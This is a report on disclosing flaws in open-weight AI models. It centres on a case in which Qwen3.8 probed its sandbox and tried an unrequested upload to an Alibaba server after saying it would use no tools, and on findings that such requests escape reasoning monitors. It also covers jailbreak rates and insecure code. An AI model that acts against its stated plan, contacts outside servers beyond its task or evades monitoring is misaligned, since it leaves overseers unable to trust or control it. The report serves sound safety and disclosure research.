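On 26 October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight preview of Alibaba's next model design, had tried to send a file to Beijing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere was running the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

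The model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket (an online folder) in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

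Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. CNA reported that there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million agent actions in that time. At one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The rate is uncertain because press accounts describe only one upload attempt. If Cohere saw one attempt in exactly 100,000 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about one in 4 million to one in 18,000.

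The announcement attracted attention because companies often choose open weights to keep their data in-house. An agent running on a company's own computers can still send that data elsewhere if the computers are online. The string was only placeholder text, according to The Indian Express, so the test did not show the model trying to send anyone's data.

Starting in mid-September, before Cohere noticed, people running Qwen3.8 models as agents caught them contacting an Alibaba Cloud address that nothing in the task had mentioned. Nobody had paid these users to look, whereas Cohere funded its own tests and stood to gain from the result, since it competes with Qwen and sells AI models to governments and businesses as a "sovereign" supplier. In May, it had released its most capable model as open weights and presented it as a secure alternative to Chinese models, according to Openflows' *Cohere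 Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*.

The timing also suited Cohere. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In its announcement, Cohere urged governments to clarify whether such restrictions also covered Chinese models running on government computers. The finding could still be true, but Cohere's interest as a competitor is a reason to check it.

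### The dispute over Cohere's method

To find what had triggered the upload, Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and had the model finish it, hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though the sandbox held none. When Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk to the command, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a computer on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Most of the completions in the second group named an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files on a user's behalf.

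Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour and did not measure how often it would happen otherwise. They were right about the percentages, because a model that has been made to begin a download command has to put some address in it. If the model began such a command by itself once in 10,000 actions, and chose an address on the watchlist 23% of the time, a user would see one about once in 43,000 actions.

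But the objection does not affect the original finding. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere maintained the first upload attempt happened without any such help. Forced completions can also help explain a behaviour, provided the tester runs the same commands on other models.

The blog int8 later did this with four models, including the older and smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and collected 100,000 completions from each. Qwen3.5-9B named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B did, a Chinese model from a developer without a cloud business. But it also produced an OpenAI address about as often as an Alibaba one, and nobody suspects OpenAI of planting its address in Qwen. This suggests that models repeat addresses from their training data, but it doesn't establish why Qwen3.8 made its requests, because int8 did not test that version.

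### What the re-examinations found

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere uploaded the raw records of its tests to Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. According to IBTimes UK, one reader who had doubted the story went through the records and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

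Security and testing companies soon repeated parts of the work. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* summarises two of these studies, which focused on a more frequent behaviour, requests to an Alibaba server in Singapore. Zenity Labs, which specialises in the security of AI agents, found that the behaviour began with the Qwen3.8 family. It looked for a particular input that triggers the requests, which would have been a classic sign of a backdoor, and found none. Vals AI, which evaluates models, noted that many of the requests used invented addresses. Both companies thought an accident was more likely than a backdoor, but neither ruled out a backdoor.

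The evidence supports that judgment. Zenity collected 93,000 completions. It found the Alibaba address in 253 of the 31,000 from Qwen3.8-27B (0.8%) and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. Vals searched its existing test records and found such requests from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the 3.7 versions. Some of the invented addresses contained dates from the period when Alibaba may have been training the models to act as agents.

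That kind of training could easily produce this behaviour. Developers train a model in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward it for completing tasks. If many of those environments fetched or stored files through Alibaba's servers, the model could learn to use the same addresses elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that his company had seen its own models get "really creative" in trying to leave their sandboxes.

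A further rerun recorded no uploads in 170 runs, which is weak evidence about the upload Cohere reported. Even if each run had included 100 actions, for 17,000 in total, the rerun would have had only a 16% chance of recording an event that happens once in 100,000 actions.

One team used the weights to study where the choice of address arises. Forum AI, a newsletter, reports that the team ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and gave it a fake error message when it tried to open a web page. In 74 runs the model then tried to contact the Alibaba proxy, and its written reasoning never mentioned Alibaba in those runs. The team identified the neurons (small computing units inside the model) behind the behaviour and switched them off. Switching them off while the model reasoned made little difference (17 requests in 128 runs, compared with 14 normally), but switching them off while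 it wrote the address stopped the requests completely.

This explains how a model can write that it will do one thing and then do another without planning to deceive anyone. It also means a company cannot catch these requests by monitoring the model's reasoning. In 47 of the 512 runs, the model sent the full address of the page it was reading to a public page-fetching service, which could reveal more about the user's work. It usually named that service in its reasoning first.

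### What the weights could not settle

All these studies examined the finished model. The best evidence of whether someone at Alibaba intended the behaviour would be the training tasks, the reward code and the logs of network traffic during training. If thousands of ordinary tasks had used the same proxy and the same form of address, an accident would be by far the best explanation. If the address appeared in none of them, there would be more reason to suspect intent.

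Failing to find a trigger is only weak evidence that nobody planted a backdoor, because someone who planted one would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. Alibaba could publish its records or show them to an independent auditor, but outsiders would still have to trust that the records were complete and genuine.

Users could act without knowing whether the behaviour was intentional, though their measures protect only the people who install them. Some wrote tools that blocked requests to known addresses but missed any others. One attempt to suppress the behaviour inside the model took three rounds because the model kept writing the same request in other ways. One agent program adopted a more general rule that lets the agent contact an outside computer only if the user's instructions or an earlier result has already named it.

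### Findings from security vendors

CrowdStrike, an American security company, published a study of DeepSeek-R1's code in November 2025. It ran the released weights on its own machines, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results. It gave the model programming tasks with and without politically sensitive details that had nothing to do with the code. Without such details, 19% of the answers had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. The model refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, though it had often worked out a complete answer in its reasoning first.

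CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions had given some words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. As in the Qwen case, testing the weights revealed the pattern but could only suggest a cause. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it also stood to gain business from publicizing the finding.

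According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton also found, in 2026, that some Chinese models write more vulnerable code under certain conditions. Booz Allen does much of its business with the US government, so it isn't neutral either, but a second study makes it less likely that the pattern was just a result of the prompts CrowdStrike used.

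The same article describes how Nous Research, an American AI company, retrained Qwen3.8-27B on about 53 million tokens to reduce its political bias and released the result as Arete-27B. By Nous's own measure, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and the model remained as good at carrying out tasks. Nous cited the research on insecure code as one reason for the work, but the published result concerns political answers, so it doesn't establish that Arete writes safer code.

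Cisco, which sells AI security products, has published two comparisons of AI models. In January 2025, its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek-R1 for less than $50, and all 50 succeeded. Headlines focused on the 100% success rate, but the same attack worked 96% of the time on Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B and 86% on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. With only 50 requests, R1 and Llama differed by two answers, which could easily be chance.

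The second comparison, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), covered eight open-weight models. Cisco attacked them with single messages and then with longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. The conversations' success rates ranged from 26% against a small Google model to 93% against Mistral Large 2, two to ten times the rates for single messages. A developer that tests its model only with single messages could therefore publish an honest but very misleading score.

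### A weakness that reached the next model

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that helped test the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. It found that V4-Pro still had a weakness already publicly known from an earlier DeepSeek model. The new release was DeepSeek's easiest opportunity to act on the earlier finding, because a developer has complete control over its next release.

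DeepSeek may never have seen the report, may have seen it and had other priorities, or may have tried to remove the weakness and failed. Outsiders cannot determine which of these happened by examining the new weights, and each would need a different remedy. A better reporting channel would help only in the first case.

Moonshot tried to reduce one danger in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 5 November. Colville reports that the company removed hazardous hacking material from the training data, which by the company's estimate lowered the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. But the model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity test, up from 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot concluded that better general programming data had also made the model better at hacking.

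In July, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. When Artificial Analysis later tested K3.1 Pro on cybersecurity tasks, the model refused none of them on safety grounds. Moonshot may not have regarded the July result as a flaw, since it said it wanted to make defensive tools widely available and not leave them "concentrated" in a few closed systems. More evidence of a behaviour will not get it fixed if the developer does not consider it a flaw.

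### The cases side by side

| Finding | Who found it, and who paid | What the finder stood to gain | Who checked it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B's scores were wrong (2024) | Artificial Analysis, at its own expense, and unpaid hobbyists | Reputation | Many testers, within days | Shumer apologised and Chaudhary published the training data |
| Open-weight models give way to persistent attackers (2025) | Cisco | Customers for its security products | Waterloo and FAR.AI later defeated the safeguards of 21 models by other means | Nothing in the copies already released |
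| Political details make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure (2025) | CrowdStrike | Customers for its security products | Booz Allen Hamilton found a related pattern in some Chinese models | Nothing in the copies already released |
| Qwen3.8 contacts Alibaba's servers unprompted (2026) | Unpaid users, then Cohere at its own expense | Cohere: sales to governments and businesses | Zenity Labs, Vals AI and others, within weeks | Some users blocked the requests |
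| DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an old weakness (2026) | FAR.AI, which relies on grants and donations | Reputation and further grants | FAR.AI's test was itself a check on an earlier finding | The weakness had already survived into the new model |

Commercial interest did not stop these findings from being published, and in three of the five cases it probably helped. But all five concern well-known models and were interesting enough to attract attention, so people probably check ordinary findings less often than these cases suggest. Only the Reflection case ended with the people responsible publicly correcting their claims, and they corrected scores, which is much easier than correcting a model.

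### Where a report can go

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can write to the developer, but that may achieve nothing, as Mindgard said happened with Moonshot. They can also post on the model's Hugging Face discussion page, where people about to download the model may see it. People who have already downloaded it have little reason to return.

Several public catalogues accept reports. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and the AI Vulnerability Database records ways models fail. Both keep information for later researchers, but neither can require a developer to respond. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has relayed reports of software vulnerabilities between finders and vendors since 1988, also handles some that involve AI.

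For ordinary software, such reports are useful because each confirmed vulnerability gets a number in a public list called CVE, and companies run scanners that compare the list with the software on their machines. This works because each piece of software has a name and a version. A scanner may not recognise the origin of a model that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed and renamed. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from, but it relies on them to do so and doesn't cover copies that companies keep privately.

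Some developers also pay for reports, but their programmes usually cover only the developer's own service and a limited set of problems, such as methods for getting around every safeguard at once. A finding that a downloaded model writes insecure code when asked about Tibet may not fit any of the categories.

### The proposal by Longpre and colleagues

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues, proposed a common system for reporting flaws in AI models. The system would cover problems such as bias and dangerous advice as well as security vulnerabilities. The proposal has three parts: a standard report form, protection for researchers, and a shared body to pass reports to everyone they affect.

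The finder uses the form to report which system and version has the flaw, what happened, which policy the flaw violates, how serious and common it is, and whom it might affect. The finder should also include enough material to repeat the result, and statistical evidence if the flaw appears only sometimes. If Cohere had started with such a form, it would have had to separate the unprompted upload from the forced completions, and critics would have had the records from the first day.

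The proposal to protect researchers, known as safe harbour, builds on an earlier paper by Longpre and others and an open letter that more than 350 people signed in 2024. They asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters less for open weights, since downloaders don't need an account, but it still matters when an inspector compares the weights with the developer's own service. A licence that bans certain uses, as Llama's does, could also give the developer grounds to object to a test that produces dangerous instructions.

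A company's promise does not protect anyone from criminal law. In Britain, for example, it is illegal to create child sexual abuse images even to test whether a model can produce them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations carry out such tests, which no developer could have authorised.

The shared body would resemble the CERT center. It would receive a report, work out which other models have the same flaw, alert their developers and the companies that host them, and agree on a publication date. Longpre and colleagues emphasise that flaws often transfer between models. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several, so a finder who writes to only one developer leaves the others uninformed.

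### What companies and governments have adopted

Safe harbour has made the most progress. In January 2026 HackerOne, which curl uses to receive reports, published a standard statement that firms can use to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems. It protects researchers only if the firm whose system they study has adopted it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. These developers may normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues had asked for, but it is voluntary. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer,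 and Meta had refused to sign, so the commitment did not cover several of the main producers of open weights.

The United States has been less willing to change the law. Researchers asked the Copyright Office to exempt tests of AI systems from the ban on getting around digital locks. The Office declined in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service rather than the ban.

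Longpre and colleagues described a body that would route reports about models to everyone affected, but it does not yet seem to exist in that form. A company can publish a safe-harbour statement by itself, but a shared centre needs permanent staff, funding and the cooperation of competitors. The obvious funders would be the developers, but they are also the subject of the reports.

### Secrecy when thousands hold copies

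Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later. In ordinary software, the developer often gets about 90 days. Linux distributors also have a private mailing list where they learn of serious flaws up to two weeks before the public does, so that they can all release fixes on the same day. Membership is limited to prevent leaks.

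Every company running a copy of a popular open-weight model can act on a report about it, but nobody has a list of these companies. Even with a list, warning them all in secret would be nearly impossible. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the report before publication, the chance of it staying secret would be 95% with ten recipients, 61% with 100 and less than 1% with 1,000.

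A finder could therefore first tell the developer and the few companies that host the model for most customers. They can add filters within days, before anybody retrains the model. The filters would protect people who use the model through those hosts, but companies running private copies would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers. The finder may also be able to publish a way to protect against the flaw without publishing the full method of attack. For example, a company can block its agents from contacting unknown addresses without knowing which prompt makes Qwen contact Alibaba.

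How much secrecy is worthwhile depends on who could exploit the flaw. Early publication did little harm in the Qwen case, because users had already discussed the requests online for weeks and could block them at once. According to IBTimes UK, Cohere's test took place on the Friday before its Monday announcement, so Alibaba would have had at most three days to act on a private report. Secrecy is more worthwhile for a new method of extracting instructions for a biological weapon, because publication would help attackers immediately and updates to other people's copies of the model would not stop them.

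### Why corrections spread slowly

Even a downstream developer that knows about a correction may wait to adopt it, because it must repeat its own tests on the new version. A bank whose model was approved for use with customers may need approval again for the new version. Many firms deliberately stay on one version for this reason.

Fine-tuned models are even harder to correct, because training has mixed the firm's own changes with the original weights. The safest course is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which requires the original fine-tuning data and more computing.

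There is a cheaper method that sometimes works. The firm subtracts the old original weights from its fine-tuned weights, which leaves only its own changes, and adds those changes to the corrected model:

new model = corrected original + (fine-tuned model − old original)

This takes little computing and no training data. It requires all the models to have the same structure, so it can't be used with a successor such as Kimi K3, whose design differs from K2.5's. It also tends to work only if the correction was small, since otherwise the firm's changes may no longer fit the weights around them. Those changes could also bring the flaw back, so the firm has to check both that the flaw is gone and that the model still serves its purposes.

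The developer could make all this easier by publishing small corrections to existing models and noting which flaw each one addresses, as software companies do. But most of the industry's effort goes into the next model, so a downstream developer has to choose between keeping a known flaw and moving to a new model whose flaws nobody has had time to find.

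## Case reports and document studies: findings that companies kept back

The findings about Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi became public because outsiders made them. Researchers have much less to go on when a developer finds a flaw in its own model and tells nobody. A case is documented if internal papers or the company's own statements establish what happened, alleged if it rests on the word of employees or critics, and inferred if the only evidence is the absence of a result that might have been reported. Most cases involving open-weight models are inferred. The better-documented cases mostly concern social media, test scores or training data, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers treat flaws in released weights.

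### Gaps in model cards and technical reports

A model card is the documentation page a developer publishes with a model. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the 500 (75.2%) had a card with safety-specific fields. Only 106 cards mentioned an acceptable-use policy.

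Readers can learn less about safety than the 75.2% figure suggests. Many cards warn that the model may generate harmful content but don't describe how anyone tested it or what went wrong. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found much the same in a smaller sample of 100 cards. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture.

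Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related words in each card and found no meaningful link between the count and the number of downloads. The count depended more on the developer, since Meta and Google used many such words and Alibaba's Qwen used few. If customers assumed the worst about silent developers, as the unravelling argument requires, the popular models should be the well-documented ones. People choosing an open-weight model apparently don't reason this way, or don't care enough about safety for it to affect their choice.

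Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the longer technical reports as well as the cards. They took the most-downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations and looked for five safeguards that matter when anyone can alter a model:

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 6 of 10 |
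| Training the model to resist later tampering | 0 |
| Testing how dangerous tampering could make it | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

### Why a gap may mean that nobody tested

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. The developer may have not used the safeguard, used it without writing about it, or had no effective method available. Only the second involves keeping anything back, and even that may be an oversight.

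A researcher can also miss information that is public. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the share of models with a usage policy from 21.2% to about 40%.

Mamirov and colleagues offer ordinary reasons for thin documentation. Writing documentation takes staff time, the engineers and the safety team often work separately, and there are several competing templates. A developer may also have chosen not to test, which disclosure theory predicts and calls strategic ignorance. But its model card would look the same as one from a developer that couldn't afford testing. Even in the worked example of Dye's model, where half of all developers had tested, only 29% of the silent ones were hiding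 a result.

### Whether disclosure is declining

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. Its team, based mainly at Stanford, gives a developer one point for each of 100 items that it discloses, such as the size of its training data or the risks it tested for. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported a sharp fall in the latest edition:

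| Edition | Developers | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports by the developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports by seven developers, and by the index team for six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 items as the first edition. Much of the rise in scores between the two editions came from information that companies first published in their reports to the index. For 2025 the team changed the items and made several harder to satisfy, which partly explains the latest fall in scores.

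The set of companies changed too. Five developers from 2024 dropped out, including the one with the top score, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, so roughly two thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change of companies.

Some of what remains reflects lower participation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company, in the year the team had to write its report. Meta submitted a report and still lost 29. Some companies also clearly stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions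 in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although these are not safety findings.

Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 to every release. Besides the 11 falls and six rises in total score, they counted 38 cases in which a release no longer met a criterion that its predecessor had met, and 28 of the reverse. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last four releases. These results are weak evidence of a decline. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would happen by chance about a third of the time. The criteria also cover only how developers trained their models.

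The model-card studies and the survey by Casper and colleagues each cover a single period, so they cannot show whether developers withhold more safety findings than they used to.

### Llama 4's private variants

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but Meta's announcement noted that it came from an "experimental chat version", which Meta did not release. When LMArena tested the released weights, they ranked 32nd.

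LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its rules. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different tests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Meta had tried 27 private variants on the site in the months before the release. They identified the variants by asking anonymous models who had made them, so the count may be slightly off. Their main objection was that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta.

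If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that variants are not equally good, and that picking the best one is ordinary product development. It added that any developer could submit as many variants as they liked, and that LMArena published scores only for models that developers went on to release.

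LMArena is right that a developer may have good reasons for choosing its best variant, but readers still need to know how many it tried, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. LMArena's last safeguard failed in Meta's case, since the version with the published score was not the one people could download. Outsiders discovered the difference because they had the released weights to compare. The same kind of selection could make a safety report look better even if every number in it were accurate, but nobody has shown that Meta did this with Llama 4's safety tests.

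### Disputes at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. When Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left in September, he described in a parting message a tension between rigorous analysis and working as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was an actor in the world and not only a research institution. OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and expanded the scope of the team's work. The messages show that people inside the company disagreed about the purpose of the research, but no one has publicly identified a finished study that OpenAI suppressed.

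In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's virtual-reality headsets. The employees said company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed the research. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager in Germany described adults making sexual approaches to his younger brother. Meta said the claims relied on a few examples to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

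Court papers describe an earlier study, from 2020, in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen had some people stop using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. In a filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta said an employee had compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. People who know they have given up Facebook may indeed report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have published the study and described its flaws, so that outsiders could judge the objection for themselves.

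The dispute at Google DeepMind is about general rules for publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. One researcher said the company would not publish a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. Another person said the company had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of provoking OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave the affected firms time to fix the flaws before publication. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies while preserving its researchers' ability to publish.

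If the ChatGPT story is true, it supports the suspicion that large developers may spare one another. But they don't always do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models and published the results.

### When disclosure leads to legal trouble

A developer may also disclose less after seeing the consequences of disclosure for others. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to suspected material with the help of child-protection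 groups.

Thiel could check the dataset only because it was public. Companies that trained on private collections of web images avoided this embarrassment, even if they used some of the same pictures. But outside scrutiny also worked, because LAION corrected the dataset, though it could not recall older copies or the models others had trained on them. LAION's openness has also done it little legal harm so far. A photographer sued it for copying one of his pictures, but Hamburg courts ruled for LAION in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025.

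There is no direct evidence that LAION's experience led other developers to disclose less. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, nine months before Thiel's report, citing competition and safety.

Meta's Llama is a better test. The report on the first Llama, in February 2023, named the sources of its training data, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. In July a group of authors sued Meta and cited that report in their complaint. Islam and Zaman note that later Llama reports have no equivalent list of named sources. The lawsuit cannot have caused the first omission, in the Llama 2 report, because the authors sued only 11 days before Meta released that model. Meta's lawyers may have anticipated the risk, though.

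The lawsuit also made internal messages public. TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that a Meta product manager had discussed training on LibGen, a much larger library of pirated books, and had listed not disclosing its use among the ways to limit the risk. The messages are evidence that staff at an open-weight developer considered hiding information for legal reasons. The information was about training data, not a safety flaw, but outsiders need to know about training data to trace many flaws.

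Secrecy did not protect Meta from the court's demand for documents, and it doesn't reliably protect closed developers either. Anthropic, which publishes neither its weights nor a list of its sources, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a similar case, as Wan and colleagues mention. A developer might still decide that publishing a list of its sources makes a lawsuit more likely.

### Sorting the evidence

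Each of these disputes mixes established facts with claims that nobody has proved:

| Case | Established | Alleged or inferred | About an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's scores | Meta advertised the score of a version it did not release | It tried 27 variants and published the best | Yes, but about ability |
| Llama's training data | A manager proposed not disclosing the use of LibGen | Later reports name fewer sources for legal reasons | Yes, but about data |
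| Meta's Facebook study | Meta stopped it and did not publish the result | The result was the reason | No |
| Meta's headset research | Employees gave Congress documents about it | Lawyers vetoed or altered findings | No |
| OpenAI's economic research | Staff disagreed about its purpose | Managers held back unwelcome results | No |
| Google DeepMind's papers | The company changed its publication policy | It blocked embarrassing papers | No |
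| LAION-5B | LAION withdrew the dataset after an outsider's report | Other developers learned to disclose less | No, a dataset |

None of these cases is a documented instance of a developer hiding a safety flaw it found in its released weights. That could mean such concealment is rare, or that it usually goes undetected. The Meta documents became public through a lawsuit and employees willing to risk their careers, and most developers of open-weight models have faced neither.

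### Results that developers did publish

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the main counterexample. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. To increase the biological risk, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It also trained the model on practice hacking challenges, which require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text.

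*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The paper also acknowledges that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method over several weeks, and published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

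Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But the result supported the decision to release gpt-oss, and disclosure theory predicts that developers will publish favourable results. A bad result would have tested OpenAI's candour more, but it might also have stopped the release, leaving no downloaded copies to pose a risk.

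Z.ai has become more open about its safeguards. Casper and colleagues looked for five safeguards in the documents for GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in 2025, and found none. A year later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write the risk framework in which Tse and colleagues recommend that developers publish detailed model cards and evaluation data alongside the weights. However, a developer can endorse the framework's procedures without publishing what it finds when it follows them.

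### Closing the weights instead

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score halved in 2025, when the index scored it on Llama 4. Meta was therefore disclosing less about a model whose weights were still public. A developer that dislikes scrutiny can stop releasing weights, but that explains only part of Meta's record since Llama 4.

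In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and gave safety as the reason. In April 2026 Axios reported the launch of Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, and this time Meta did not release the weights. In August, according to the Hindustan Times, Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. Meta still releases some models openly, but it has become more selective.

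A company can close a model and still publish awkward results about it. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark included a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. There is also no public evidence that Meta closed the model to avoid scrutiny, and keeping a valuable product from competitors would be reason enough to close it.

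Outside inspectors lose more when a company withholds a model's weights than when it hides a test result, because with the weights they can run the test themselves.

### Evaluators' contracts

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and that permission usually comes with conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing, and it sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The contract also makes the outputs of unreleased models, and its own terms, confidential.

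OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that payment never depends on the result. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after such a review. These are good evidence that some reports pass review, but if OpenAI had refused others, the evaluators might not be free to say so.

Another excerpt makes an exception for results from a version that OpenAI has already made generally available. People who download released weights are in a stronger position still, because they usually sign no contract with the developer. But they find flaws only after copies have spread, whereas an evaluator under contract may find one in time for the developer to fix it.

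*Frontier AI Auditing* describes OpenAI's arrangements as typical in that developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and rarely publish the terms. Some developers don't name the evaluators they used. The paper proposes four levels of audit, each with deeper access than the last. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the technology and organisations needed for that do not exist yet.

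### Embedded assessors

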